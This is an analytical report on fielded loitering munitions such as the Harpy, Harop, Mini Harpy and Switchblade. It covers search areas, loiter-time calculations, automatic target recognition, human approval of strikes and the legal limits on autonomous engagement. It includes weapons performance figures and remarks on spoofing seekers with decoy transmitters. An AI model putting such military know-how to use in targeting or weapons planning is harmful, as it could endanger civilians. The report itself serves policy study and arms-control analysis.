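# Search areas, loiter times and automatic target recognition in fielded loitering munitions

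## What loitering munitions are and which limits can be set on them

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before it attacks. It flies to a place where its operators expect a target, searches with its own sensors and destroys itself in the strike. Israeli companies began developing these weapons in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars, and the Harpy was the first well-known example. Since the early 2010s, makers have added much smaller types, some of which a single soldier can carry, such as the American Switchblade 300. Armed forces have used loitering munitions in Libya, in the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and in Ukraine. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites an estimate that the number of states producing loitering munitions rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by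 mid-2022.

Because a loitering munition can search for targets, the people who launch it may not know exactly what it will hit, where, or when. They can decide beforehand what area it searches, how long it has, what kinds of target it looks for, and whether a person must approve the attack. Public evidence on whether militaries keep to such limits in combat or widen them is patchy.

Loitering munitions differ from missiles in how much they search. A crew normally fires a guided missile at a target it has already located, and a missile that homes in by itself has little time or room to search. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, a missile that also attacks air-defence sites. The HARM has about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles between launch and detonation, while the Harpy has 2.5 hours and more than 300 miles. Operators of many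 loitering munitions can also call off an attack, which many missiles do not allow.

A loitering munition carries its warhead in its own body, so a strike destroys the whole machine, whereas a drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper releases its weapons and returns to base. The loss is affordable for the small types, which are cheap by military standards. Bode and Watts put the price of a Switchblade 300 at about $50,000, compared with an estimated $32 million for some versions of the Reaper.

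The boundaries of the category are unclear. Operators can land and recover some loitering munitions that have not found a target. The Iranian Shahed-136, by contrast, flies to preloaded coordinates without searching and, according to analysts, cannot hit anything that moves. Some analysts prefer to call it a one-way attack drone, and Bode and Watts left it out of their catalogue partly because of doubt about whether it is a loitering munition. Operators can use some true loitering munitions in the same way, by entering the position of a stationary target, so a confirmed strike by one of these weapons does not prove that it searched for its target.

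### One mission from launch to strike

Before launch, someone chooses the search area, where the weapon is to look for targets, and loads a route or a set of coordinates. For some weapons they also load a target profile, which is the sensor pattern the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal or the image of a tank. The weapon then takes off from a rail, a tube or the ground. The operator indicates where it should go or what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer does most of the flying.

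The weapon circles over the search area while its sensors look for a match. What happens after a detection depends on the weapon and how its users operate it. According to their makers, most current types send video to a control station, often a rugged laptop or tablet, where a person inspects the object and orders the attack. Human approval means a person's decision, before the strike, to attack a particular target. Other weapons can attack on the match alone. In an autonomous engagement, the weapon selects and strikes a target after launch without a person approving that target. The Harpy can do this by design, but it is unclear whether any military has fielded it in that mode.

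The attack can still be stopped at this point. If a civilian walks into view, an operator with a working video link can abort the attack and, with some types, send the weapon round for another attempt. A radar-homing weapon without a camera breaks off and resumes circling when the radar stops transmitting. The operator can respond to anything visible on the screen, but the automatic abort responds only to the loss of the signal, so the attack would continue even if a bus were parked beside the radar. Some autonomous weapons also have fail-safes that cancel the mission or destroy the weapon if it enters a situation its programming does not allow.

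Human approval and the operator's abort both need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Brookings points out that requiring human approval makes the weapon less useful on battlefields where communications fail, which is where it would otherwise be most useful. Militaries therefore have a standing reason to relax that requirement, whatever the makers promise.

### Reach, mission limits and orders

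Published accounts often do not distinguish between what a weapon can physically do, what its users set it to do on a given day, and what their superiors allowed.

The flight envelope covers the physical part: the limits of range and endurance. Endurance is the total time the weapon can stay in the air. Loiter time is the part of the endurance left for searching once the weapon has reached its search area. Since the weapon need not keep fuel for a return trip, the relation is simple:

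loiter time = endurance − (distance to the search area ÷ cruising speed)

The time a loitering munition has to search is its endurance minus the time it takes to reach the search area. A hypothetical weapon with one hour of endurance and a cruising speed of 100 km/h has half an hour to search an area 50 km away, but six minutes if the area is 90 km away. Many sources don't subtract the travel time. Brookings defines "loiter" as the time between launch and detonation, which is the total flight time. It gives 2.5 hours for the Harpy, while the maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises nine hours of endurance, though the two figures may describe different versions. Endurance also depends on payload. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a survey of ten weapons for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives the Australian Drone 40 a maximum of 30 to 60 minutes in the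 air, but about 12 minutes with a 110-gram payload.

Mission limits are set within the weapon's performance envelope. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), produced by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes these limits for autonomous weapons in general: a person determines where, when and for how long the system can operate, which types of target it may attack, and under what conditions it may attack by itself. A weapon that could reach 100 km might thus be limited to a search area a few kilometres across, ten minutes of operation, and a target profile that covers only one kind of radar.

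The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the entire area and for the whole period in which it is active. Users can do that only if the limits on area and time are tight enough for them to foresee what might turn up. *Target profiles* (2020), by the London-based group Article 36, likewise calls for legal obligations to control the time, duration and location of any use.

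Militaries also set limits through orders, called rules of engagement, which determine whether a unit may use the weapon in a given place, against what, and with whose permission. The same weapon with the same search area might be allowed over an empty stretch of front but forbidden over a town. SIPRI also counts keeping civilians out of an area and supervising the weapon in flight as forms of control. Both depend heavily on orders and training, so a reader can't learn about them from a brochure.

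Public sources mostly give only the technical limits of loitering munitions. Bode and Watts reviewed makers' brochures, government releases and press reports on 24 weapons, but could not establish under which rules of engagement they are operated, or whether militaries use the automatic functions they may contain. A published range is therefore best read as an upper bound on how far operators let a weapon search.

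### Radar signals and images

Loitering munitions recognise targets mainly in two ways. The older one uses a radar-homing seeker, a sensor that detects a transmitting radar and guides the weapon towards it. Before launch, users specify a set of radio characteristics, called the target profile, and the weapon compares the signals it receives with that profile. The method suits air-defence radars because few other things transmit like them, and because a military radar is what the ICRC calls a military objective "by nature", which means that its status does not depend on who is using it. But the seeker cannot detect a radar that is switched off, and the signal carries no information about who is nearby.

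The newer method uses images from daylight and infrared cameras. Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies possible targets from sensor data, here from shapes and heat patterns. It can find things that do not transmit signals, such as tanks, trucks and people. Kayser attributes the growing variety of possible target profiles to better cameras and advances in computing, including neural networks.

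Automatic target recognition is difficult because a vehicle looks different from every angle and in every kind of weather, and a civilian lorry may look just like a military one. Brookings gives the example of software that labels a tree as a person or, worse, a person as a tree. The ICRC raises another problem, which better cameras would not solve. Many objects become lawful targets only because of how people use them, and a generalised profile is poorly suited to detecting the signs of that use.

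Some weapons combine these methods. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has both a radar-homing seeker and a camera. The Drone 40, which can carry a small imaging radar, can reportedly distinguish the radar profile of a T-72 tank.

Recognition software on board a loitering munition might mark a tank on the operator's screen and wait, or the same program might start the dive. The presence of the software therefore does not show whether a person makes the decision to attack.

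### Terminal guidance and autonomous engagement

Terminal guidance automatically steers a munition onto a target that a person has already chosen, in the last part of its flight. It is common, and commentators regularly mistake it for autonomous target selection. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention, based on sensor data and a generalised target profile. Autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to a pre-defined target, does not by itself meet this definition.

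The classification therefore depends on whether an operator or the software chose the particular target. If an operator chose a tank and the software follows it for the last kilometre, that is terminal guidance, even if the radio link fails on the way down. An attack is an autonomous engagement if the software chose the tank, even though people chose the area and launched the weapon. Classification is harder when a weapon loses the chosen tank behind trees and locks on to another one. On a strict reading, that attack has become an autonomous engagement because nobody approved the second tank, but an observer with only the final seconds of video could hardly tell.

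Manufacturers' descriptions are a poor guide to how autonomous a weapon is. The Israeli company Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets", which suggests that the autonomy covers navigation and terminal guidance. Kayser notes that some companies use "autonomy" to advertise innovation while others stress the human role, perhaps because of the political debate. The popular phrase "human in the loop" is not much more reliable. Manufacturers use it for weapons whose operator approves a target that the system has found. On the five-step scale that Bode and Watts reproduce, that arrangement is "on the loop", and "in the loop" applies only when people deliberate about the target themselves or choose from a list.

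Governments have not agreed on terms either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums. The American categories come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) and rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets. The directive expressly covers guided munitions capable of automated target selection. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so American statements from before and after the update may use the same word with different meanings. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people already use the existing terms interchangeably.

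In a proposal for the update, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This bears directly on loitering munitions, because knowing that a munition only steered to the target it received would no longer be enough. A program elsewhere may have chosen the target, with a person doing little more than passing it on.

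### What would count as keeping or widening a limit

Widening a limit means using a larger search area, a longer loiter time, more kinds of target or less human approval than the weapon's stated purpose or earlier practice allowed, and keeping a limit means staying within what they allowed. Each limit has to be judged separately because one can widen while another tightens. For example, a unit might drop human approval and shrink the search area to compensate.

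To judge whether operators have kept to a limit or widened it, we need to know what the limit was. Suppose a weapon with a range of 40 km hits a truck 35 km from its launcher. The strike is within the weapon's range, but nobody outside the unit can tell whether it was within the limits set for the mission unless someone has published the search area. If the maker releases a version with twice the endurance, the weapon can fly for longer, but the operators have widened a limit only if they then search for longer or over more ground than before.

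A weapon's stated purpose can also be too broad to serve as a baseline. The Israeli firm UVision markets its Hero-120 against tanks, vehicles, concrete fortifications and "other soft targets in populated urban areas", which seems to cover almost any battlefield use. The only baseline for detecting a change in how such a weapon is used is the user's own earlier practice.

Human approval is the hardest of the four limits to assess, because it can weaken while formally remaining in place. The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once. SIPRI, drawing on research into aviation and air defence, describes how people who supervise reliable machines come to over-trust them and stop checking. An operator who confirms every prompt in two seconds has still formally approved each target. Showing that such approval is weaker than before would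 require evidence of how operators made their decisions, and that evidence is rare.

General claims that the limits are loosening need some care for the same reason. The ICRC sees a recent trend towards fewer constraints on where militaries use autonomous weapons and against what. Bode and Watts trace a shift from heavy anti-radar designs to portable ones for use against people and in cities. This is good evidence of what industry offers and armies buy. But an army that buys a broad-purpose weapon and uses it for that purpose has not widened any limits in the sense above, though the world's stock of loitering munitions has certainly become less restricted. Where no limit is public, a lack of reported breaches is very weak evidence of restraint.

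The evidence comes in several kinds, which can show different things:

- Makers' documents state a weapon's purpose and its flight envelope, and so supply a starting point, if often a flattering one.
- Catalogues set many weapons side by side and expose contradictions between published figures, most of which go back to the makers.
- Wreckage can reveal which sensors and computers a weapon carried, and hence what it might have been able to do.
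- Tests and calculations can show how often recognition software goes wrong under stated conditions.
- Reports from particular wars can establish that a weapon was present and sometimes what it hit; they seldom establish the mode in which it flew.
- Strike records, where someone has collected enough of them, can show changes over time in distance and in types of target, with a bias towards the attacks that somebody filmed and chose to publish.
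- Military rules set out the approval that commanders require on paper.
- Testimony from operators and officials is the most direct route to the limits people really set, and it comes from people with reasons to describe their own conduct favourably.

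## Makers' documents on radar-homing weapons: the Harpy family

Air forces long sent crewed aircraft to destroy or silence the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, so that other aircraft could fly safely over enemy territory. *Loitering Munitions*, a sponsored Naval News article about the products of Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls this work "ultra-dangerous". IAI designed the Harpy in the 1980s to take over this work. Defenders move their radars and may switch them on only briefly, so the attacker often has no position to aim at. The Harpy circles where a radar is likely to be and waits for it to transmit. IAI advertises on its product page that crews can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

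*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy. South Korea bought 100 Harpys in 1997 for about $50 million, according to Flight International. That is roughly $500,000 each, or ten times the price of a Switchblade 300.

### From launch to attack

The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help, gives the fullest public account of a Harpy mission. The crew programmes the weapon on the ground and launches it from a canister, normally on a truck. The Harpy then flies by itself to a "loitering area" the crew has already defined, and circles there while its seeker listens for radar transmissions. Onboard software compares each signal with a database of known air-defence systems. When it finds a match, the weapon dives onto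 the source without waiting for a person to approve the target.

According to an earlier version of IAI's product page, which Watts and Bode quote, the Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes circling if the radar goes silent. It can attack again when it detects another match, and IAI's description does not limit the second match to the same radar.

According to *以色列海軍之研究*, a Chinese-language study of the Israeli navy, a Harpy that detects more than one radar can attack the one its software ranks as the greatest threat. The study also reports that if the defenders keep their radars off for the whole mission, the weapon flies to a preset airspace before its fuel runs out and destroys itself there so that the enemy cannot recover it.

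The sources disagree about whether the Harpy can attack a radar that has switched off its transmitter. Flight International, in an undated report on the South Korean purchase, wrote that it could. But the same report says South Korea was negotiating for improved versions that could attack non-radiating targets, which it would hardly have needed if the existing weapon could already do this. IAI's account of an automatic abort is therefore more credible, at least for the versions it describes.

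People therefore decide before a Harpy mission where the weapon circles, which radar signals count as a match, and when to launch. Which radar it attacks then depends on which ones transmit. This is an autonomous engagement in the sense used here, except possibly when a crew already knows of one radar at one site and loads only that radar's signal. In that case the crew has arguably chosen the target, and the Harpy works like a homing missile that can wait a very long time before it attacks.

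### Nine hours and 200 kilometres

IAI's earlier page listed an endurance of nine hours and a range of 200 km for the Harpy. The current page lists neither, but both figures still circulate widely.

The nine hours cover the whole flight, including the trip to the search area. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* gives about nine hours of air time at an average of 120 km/h for the Harpy NG, a new version that IAI unveiled in 2016. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a product page from the American company that now markets the weapon in the United States, also gives a mission time of up to nine hours. At 120 km/h, reaching a search area 200 km away takes an hour and forty minutes, which leaves a little over seven hours for searching. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) gives a loiter time of about six hours but doesn't state the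 distance.

Ynetnews also reports that the nine hours were a 40 per cent increase on the previous model, which implies about six and a half hours for the older Harpy. So a difference between versions cannot by itself explain why Brookings gives only 2.5 hours between launch and detonation. Flight International reports that the early Harpy loiters for two hours at about 400 km from its launcher. The Brookings figure is close to that and may be a mislabelled loiter time.

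The Harpy's published range of 200 km may be the distance at which a crew can stay in radio contact with it, although it doesn't need contact to attack. The weapon can fly much farther, since nine hours at 120 km/h is more than 1,000 km, and the early Harpy could apparently search at twice the published range. The Harop, a related weapon that an operator guides by camera, has the same published range, which The Aviationist attributes to the reach of the Harop's data link. The two weapons share an airframe and a ground control shelter, so the Harpy's figure may have the same origin.

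Neither figure limits the search area. IAI's brochure and product page give no typical or maximum size for a loitering area, though the product page promises "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace", which suggests something larger than a circle around one suspected site. It is also unclear whether the boundary limits where the weapon flies or where its targets can be. The Aviationist describes the loitering area as the place where the Harpy orbits, but a radio receiver can pick up signals from well outside that area. Defense Update writes of emitters "in an area of responsibility assigned to it", which would be a limit on targets. A lawyer judging in advance every strike the weapon might make would need to know which description is correct.

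### The datalink and the Harpy NG

A defender who switches off the radar cannot use it to guide missiles, which helps the attacker, but the battery survives. According to *以色列海軍之研究*, some foreign customers asked IAI for a version that could recognise and attack a silent radar by sight.

In the early 2000s IAI was working on a Harpy that Flight International described as having a second, camera-based sensor and a datalink, a radio connection through which a ground station or an aircraft could send it information in flight. A force could launch a "squadron" of these weapons into a preselected area, then send continuous updates on potential targets and set the order in which to attack them. This gave people some influence over target selection after launch, but not necessarily a veto, since a weapon can follow a priority list without anyone approving each attack. It is unclear how many of these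 Harpys IAI delivered, if any. The later Harop replaced the radar-homing seeker with a camera and an operator.

The Harpy NG ("New Generation") kept the Harpy's autonomous design. IAI announced at the 2016 Singapore Airshow that the new seeker covered much lower frequencies, "to deal with all types of air defence radars", and that the Harop's airframe gave the weapon more range, altitude and loiter time. According to Defense Update, the seeker covered lower frequencies because air-defence radars had moved to lower bands.

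The seeker's frequency range is a physical limit, like endurance, and the database that users load determines which of the received signals lead to an attack. A seeker that can receive more frequencies therefore does not necessarily widen the target profile, since a user could load the same few radars as before. But the old seeker could not receive some radars' signals, and whether the weapon attacks those radars now depends on the database.

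Ynetnews reports that operators can programme the Harpy NG in advance with several attack scenarios, so that if it doesn't find its primary target, it goes on to a secondary target or crashes in a predetermined area. The crash area is a safeguard, similar to the self-destruct airspace of the original Harpy. It is less clear whether the secondary target is one too. Planners might examine it as carefully as the first, or they might include it to avoid wasting an expensive weapon and check it less closely. The published descriptions don't show which is usual.

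### The Mini Harpy's two modes

The Mini Harpy weighs about 50 kg. The Aviationist describes a separate mode for each of its two sensors. The weapon can autonomously select and attack a radar that is transmitting, while an operator uses the camera to search for and pick targets that do not transmit. In both modes, the operator can abort the attack until the last moment and send the weapon back to its orbit.

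An operator who can abort an attack has more control than a Harpy crew, but not aborting doesn't amount to approving the target. In the autonomous mode, the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, whether they are satisfied, distracted or cut off by jamming.

The two sensors can also work together. According to Naval News, the radar-homing seeker covers a wide area and can point the camera at whatever it detects. Watts and Bode note that this lets the operator look at the target radar and approve the strike. The camera could thus show what is beside the target, which the original Harpy cannot do. Whether users have to look before a strike would depend on their orders.

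IAI's own texts do not fit this two-mode account neatly. When IAI (2019) launched the weapon, it stressed operator control "up to the last moment". Its undated product page offers a human in the loop "or Fully Autonomous operation as an option", without limiting the option to radars. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types", as well as a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. Taken literally, the first claim extends autonomous attack from radars to everything the camera can recognise, but it could also be loose wording for automatic tracking of a target that the operator has approved. Army Recognition's *IAI’s Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025) supports the second reading, since it describes the operator using the camera to find vehicles, launchers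 and command posts after a radar shuts down.

Even on the milder reading, the Mini Harpy has a much wider set of targets than the Harpy. Switching off its radar no longer protects a battery, because the same weapon can still attack the launchers beside it. The radar-homing seeker could attack only emitting radars, which was a military weakness. IAI remedied this by adding other targets, but it also added an operator for attacks on them.

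The Mini Harpy has less time to search. IAI gave its endurance as two hours in 2019, but the 2025 brochure gives one hour, the product page "at least 80 minutes" and Naval News about an hour and a half. All give a range of 100 km. With one hour of endurance, the loiter time at full range depends on cruising speed, which IAI does not publish. At the brochure's 200 knots (about 370 km/h), the weapon would arrive with about 44 minutes left, but Army Recognition calls that a dash speed. At the Harpy NG's average of 120 km/h, it would have ten minutes left.

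### Taiwan's Chien Hsiang

Taiwan's National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology makes a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang. Outside observers have called it a near-copy of the Harpy, but the institute's officials call the resemblance coincidental. Watts and Bode record a range of 1,000 km and an endurance of five hours. If both figures describe the same flight, the weapon would have to average 200 km/h to cover that distance, leaving no time to search.

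Like the Harpy, the Chien Hsiang reportedly breaks off its attack and resumes circling when a radar goes silent. The institute's officials say it can then fly more than 500 km further while waiting for the signal to return. Analysts think it could attack without human approval, though Watts and Bode say only that this is possible. They list a camera among its sensors. Taiwan planned to have 104 of them by 2025. The institute's promotional material shows an attack on what appears to be a Chinese aircraft carrier group, so the targeted radars are far from any town.

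### Whether a radar is a safe target profile

Defenders of radar-homing weapons can argue that an air-defence radar is about as safe a target as an autonomous weapon could have, because its signal is distinctive and it is a military object. Even critics of autonomous weapons accept part of this argument. ICRC (2021) recommended limiting autonomous weapons to particular types of target, such as objects that are military by nature. Bode and Watts, who want a binding treaty, recommend the same restriction.

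The argument is good as far as the choice of object goes. Airports, weather services and merchant ships also operate radars, but a well-made database should make it possible to distinguish most of these from a missile battery's radar. The difficult cases are radars whose status depends on their use. An airport radar that has begun to feed an air-defence network may or may not have become a lawful target, and its signal would be the same either way. A careful user would leave such radars out of the database.

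An enemy can also interfere with the match. The ICRC warns that spoofing and other deceptive countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. The obvious way to deceive a radar-homing weapon is with a decoy transmitter, which costs far less than a radar. A decoy on an empty hill wastes the attacker's Harpy, but the weapon may fly into a block of flats if the enemy puts the decoy on its roof.

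The more serious objection is that the seeker cannot detect people near a real radar. According to *以色列海軍之研究*, the Harpy's strike damages the antenna and the facilities around it. The Harpy NG carries a 15 kg warhead. IAI's emphasis on accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because a weapon that hits the transmitting antenna precisely can still kill people in the house next door.

Radars also move. When announcing the Mini Harpy, IAI's Boaz Levy spoke of "fast moving targets that 'blink' for a few seconds at a time". Many air-defence radars travel on trucks, and a truck can drive from open country into a town in much less time than a Harpy can loiter. Crews may do this because buildings offer cover. An area that was empty at launch may hold a radar in a school car park five hours later. The ICRC expects commanders to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike,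 and such a move is surely foreseeable. Because the Harpy has no camera or datalink, the commander can allow for it only by choosing an area with no towns in it, or a time too short for much to change.

The legal requirement conflicts with the Harpy's main selling point. IAI recommends it when the user does not know where the radar is. The less the user knows, the larger the search area and the longer the wait have to be, and the harder it becomes to judge every possible strike beforehand. A Harpy without a datalink is unusual among autonomous weapons because it searches for hours, on the move, with no supervision. In 2021 the ICRC found that most autonomous weapons operated in autonomous mode only for short periods, that many were fixed in place, and that a person supervised almost all of them in real time.

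A transmitting radar is therefore a narrow target profile, but it is safe only under further conditions. These may well hold at sea or over an empty desert, but mostly would not over a populated area. Bode and Watts recommend that militaries never use loitering munitions as autonomous weapons over populated areas, whatever the target. IAI's documents can show what the Harpy attacks, but not whether a given mission is safe, because that depends on the area and the time, which the user sets and IAI does not publish.

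### Evidence of use in the autonomous mode

The doubt about whether any military has let the Harpy attack autonomously goes back to a note by Bode and Watts. They wrote in 2023 that it "remains unclear" whether systems such as the Harpy had been in service in an autonomous mode, and cited the ICRC's 2021 position paper. The ICRC paper is, if anything, more definite, since it lists "loitering weapons with autonomous modes used against radars and possibly vehicles" among the autonomous weapons "already in use". Its wording still leaves room for doubt, because a weapon with an autonomous mode may have attacked radars with that mode switched off.

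"Mode" may be the wrong word for the original Harpy, because the published descriptions mention only one way for it to attack. It had no camera through which an operator could inspect a target, so if an armed force has fired one at a radar in combat, nobody approved the target after launch. The open questions are whether that has happened and whether the crew had picked out the particular radar before launch. With the later versions that have datalinks or cameras, an operator might have approved the target after launch.

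Documents published since 2023 add only a little evidence on this question. The ICRC stated in 2026 that certain loitering munitions already in use are autonomous weapons or have autonomous modes. This confirms its earlier position, but the passage names no weapon and no strike. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for what it calls a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", but gives no date, place or user. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) makes the same claim in the same words for a weapon with an operator. The Harpy brochure also claims more than 40 years of operational experience, although Defense Update dates the first version's entry into service to the early 1990s. The brochure is weak evidence that the Harpy has been used in combat and no evidence of the mode in which it was used.

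In June 2026, IAI agreed that Palladyne AI would make the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy and market them to the US Department of War (Singsit, 2026, *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*). An American purchase might eventually lead to more disclosure about how crews set the loitering area and who approves an attack, but the agreement covers only production and sales. The 2020 attacks on Armenian radars do not settle these questions for the Harpy, because the weapon reported there was the Harop.

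## Makers' documents on camera-guided weapons: Harop, Switchblade and Lancet

The Harop was developed from the Harpy and attacks many of the same targets, but an operator guides it using video from its camera, so it needs a radio link. Companies that sell camera-guided weapons therefore have to explain what the operator decides and what the weapon does if the link is lost. They have published a good deal about the operator's decisions but very little about lost links.

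### How an operator attacks with the Harop

Before launch, the crew defines a "holding area". The Harop flies there by itself and circles. According to an older version of IAI's product page, which Watts and Bode quote, the operator then directs "the selected" Harop to the target area and uses the video to choose a target. The weapon tracks the target, dives on it and explodes on impact. The word "selected" suggests that one crew may keep several Harops circling and pick one for each attack. According to a fuller copy of the text on ArmsNet, an online weapons database, the operator can abort an attack, after which the Harop goes back to circling and can attack again.

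Software controls the flight, tracking and dive. According to Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, which draws on an unnamed IAI official, the operator decides when to attack and when to abort, while the Harop runs "its own automatic processes", which the article does not explain. The official said that the operator can call off the dive seconds before impact.

IAI's newer texts describe a smaller role for the operator. In its October 2025 brochure, IAI writes that the Harop seeks targets in a designated area, locates and identifies them, plans an attack route and strikes, while a person in a remote control post supervises and can abort. The current IAI product page repeats the sentence about seeking and identifying targets but does not mention the operator. Supervising an attack gives a person less control than choosing its target. However, the change in wording is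 more likely to reflect new copywriting than a new way of attacking, because neither text mentions recognition software and the brochure still lists "Man-in-the-loop attack" among the highlights.

Few military targets fall outside the Harop's stated purpose. IAI's brochure lists unmanned boats, command posts, supply depots, tanks and air defences, and the trade site Airforce Technology adds urban warfare and counter-terror operations. IAI publishes no size for the search area. The advertised endurance of nine hours again includes the flight out, although Vayu Aerospace gives the figure as nine hours "over targets". An early report, FlightGlobal's *Israel Special*, gave the Harop six hours and a satellite link through which the operator could select targets throughout. Such a link could in principle let a crew control the weapon well beyond the 200 km in IAI's older figures, but the current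 brochure and product page do not mention one.

IAI writes in its brochure that the Harop "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". A weapon that resists jamming of GNSS (satellite navigation, such as GPS) can still determine its position, but its operator may lose the video feed. IAI does not state what happens then. A Harop without a target could circle until the link returned, since it can fly for hours. During a dive it cannot wait, so it must either continue, with nobody able to stop it, or break off an attack that a person has ordered.

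### Whether the Harop homes on radars by itself

Several analysts write that the Harop, like the Harpy, can home in on radars autonomously. Watts and Bode quote one who writes that it can attack "with no human intervention, for example, by homing in on radar signals". Another calls it an "anti-radiation weapon that autonomously homes in on radar emitters". Airforce Technology lists an "anti-radar homing system" as well as cameras. If they are right, a Harop could select and strike a radar without anyone approving the target, and a person may not have chosen the Armenian radars that Harops reportedly hit in 2020.

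IAI's own statements suggest otherwise. The official in Vayu Aerospace said the "big difference" between the two weapons was that the Harop replaced the Harpy's radiation seeker with a camera and added a human operator. In a company announcement reproduced in Mönch's *Operational Loitering Munition for Naval Applications*, IAI calls the Harpy autonomous and anti-radiation, and the Harop camera-guided with a "man-in-the-loop". The 2025 Harop brochure lists only one seeker, the daylight and infrared camera.

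IAI's brochure for the Mini Harpy also suggests that the Harop does not carry both a camera and a radar-homing seeker. In it, IAI calls the Mini Harpy "the only loitering munition" with both. This is doubtful as a claim about the world market, because Watts and Bode list both sensors for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang. But IAI presumably knows its own products and would hardly have made the claim if the Harop also had both. Janes, a defence publisher, likewise describes the Mini Harpy as combining the ability to lock on to radars with an operator's camera guidance, one from each of the two older weapons.

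The disagreement probably comes from the Harop's origins. FlightGlobal introduced it as a "bigger, improved version" of an anti-radiation drone, some writers call it the Harpy 2, and IAI built it to attack air defences. "Anti-radiation" can describe either what a weapon hits or how it finds its target, so a writer who knows that the Harop hits radars may easily assume it homes on their signals. Watts and Bode class the Harop as an anti-radiation system and quote the analysts, but list only cameras among its sensors. Airforce Technology's description of the camera closely follows an IAI announcement, but IAI's wording there doesn't mention a homing system.

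The standard Harop therefore probably has no radar-homing seeker. A customer may have ordered a special version, since some asked IAI in the early 2000s to combine the two methods. Without such a seeker, the main reason analysts give for calling the Harop autonomous no longer holds, but image-recognition software could still choose a target instead of a person.

### How long a Switchblade can search

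The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade. The Switchblade 300 fits in a backpack and attacks people and light vehicles, while the larger 600 carries an anti-tank warhead. In October 2025 the company added the 400, an anti-tank weapon for a single soldier that is lighter than the 600. Operators plan missions for all three on a tablet or similar controller, so the unit that launches the weapon also decides where it searches. Because of the Switchblade's flight limits, that unit has a much smaller area to choose from than a Harop crew.

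AeroVironment often uses endurance and loiter time interchangeably. Its *Switchblade 600* product page gives more than 40 minutes for both. EDR Magazine's *Switchblade 600, the new Medium Range Loitering Munition* distinguishes the two and gives a little over 20 minutes of loiter once the weapon has reached the target area. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 400* (2025) datasheet gives the loiter time at two distances, which is rare in this market. The other rows below show the published endurance minus the travel time at the published cruising or loiter speed. AeroVironment gives most of its endurance figures as minimums, so the true times may be slightly longer.

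| Version | Endurance | Distance to search area | Time left to search | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 Block 20 | 20 min | 30 km | about 2 min | calculated |
| Switchblade 400 | 35 min | 20 km | 27 min | AeroVironment |
| Switchblade 400 | 35 min | 35 km | 15 min | AeroVironment |
| Switchblade 600 | 40 min | 40 km | about 17 min | calculated |
| Switchblade 600 Block 2 | 50 min | 60 km | about 18 min | calculated |
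| Switchblade 600 Block 2 | 50 min | 100 km | none | calculated |

Reaching 100 km requires a "forward pass", in which one ground station hands control to another nearer the target. The trip alone takes 53 minutes at loiter speed. The weapon can sprint there in about 32 minutes, but this drains the battery faster, and AeroVironment does not publish by how much. An attack at that distance only makes sense if somebody already knows roughly where the target is. A long-range Switchblade strike is therefore poor evidence that the weapon searched a wide area, and may even suggest that the search was narrow.

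AeroVironment's announcement of the Switchblade 600, carried by ASDNews as *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), describes the weapon flying up to 80 km and then making "multiple confirmatory orbits". At the cruising speed published today, flying 80 km would take about 46 minutes, leaving little or no time for orbits within its endurance of 40-odd minutes. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* page lists a loiter time of 10 to 15 minutes, but the surrounding text gives the weight of the lighter original model, so the loiter time may also be for that model.

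### Lock-on, abort and the radio link

In *Tank-Destroying Switchblade Drone Now More Lethal, Multi-Domain* (Osborn, 2025), Brian Young, who runs AeroVironment's loitering munitions business, explains that the operator watches the video and identifies a target. For terminal guidance, the Switchblade then "uses the pixels on that target" to steer itself into it. Defense Advancement's account of the Switchblade 600's launch, *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, also mentions a "required man-in-the-loop arming sequence". This is a stronger safeguard than giving the operator the option to choose, because it implies that the warhead stays unarmed until a person acts. AeroVironment's 2025 datasheet for the newest 600 does not mention the sequence, but the datasheet is a two-page advertisement, so the omission may not mean that the requirement was dropped.

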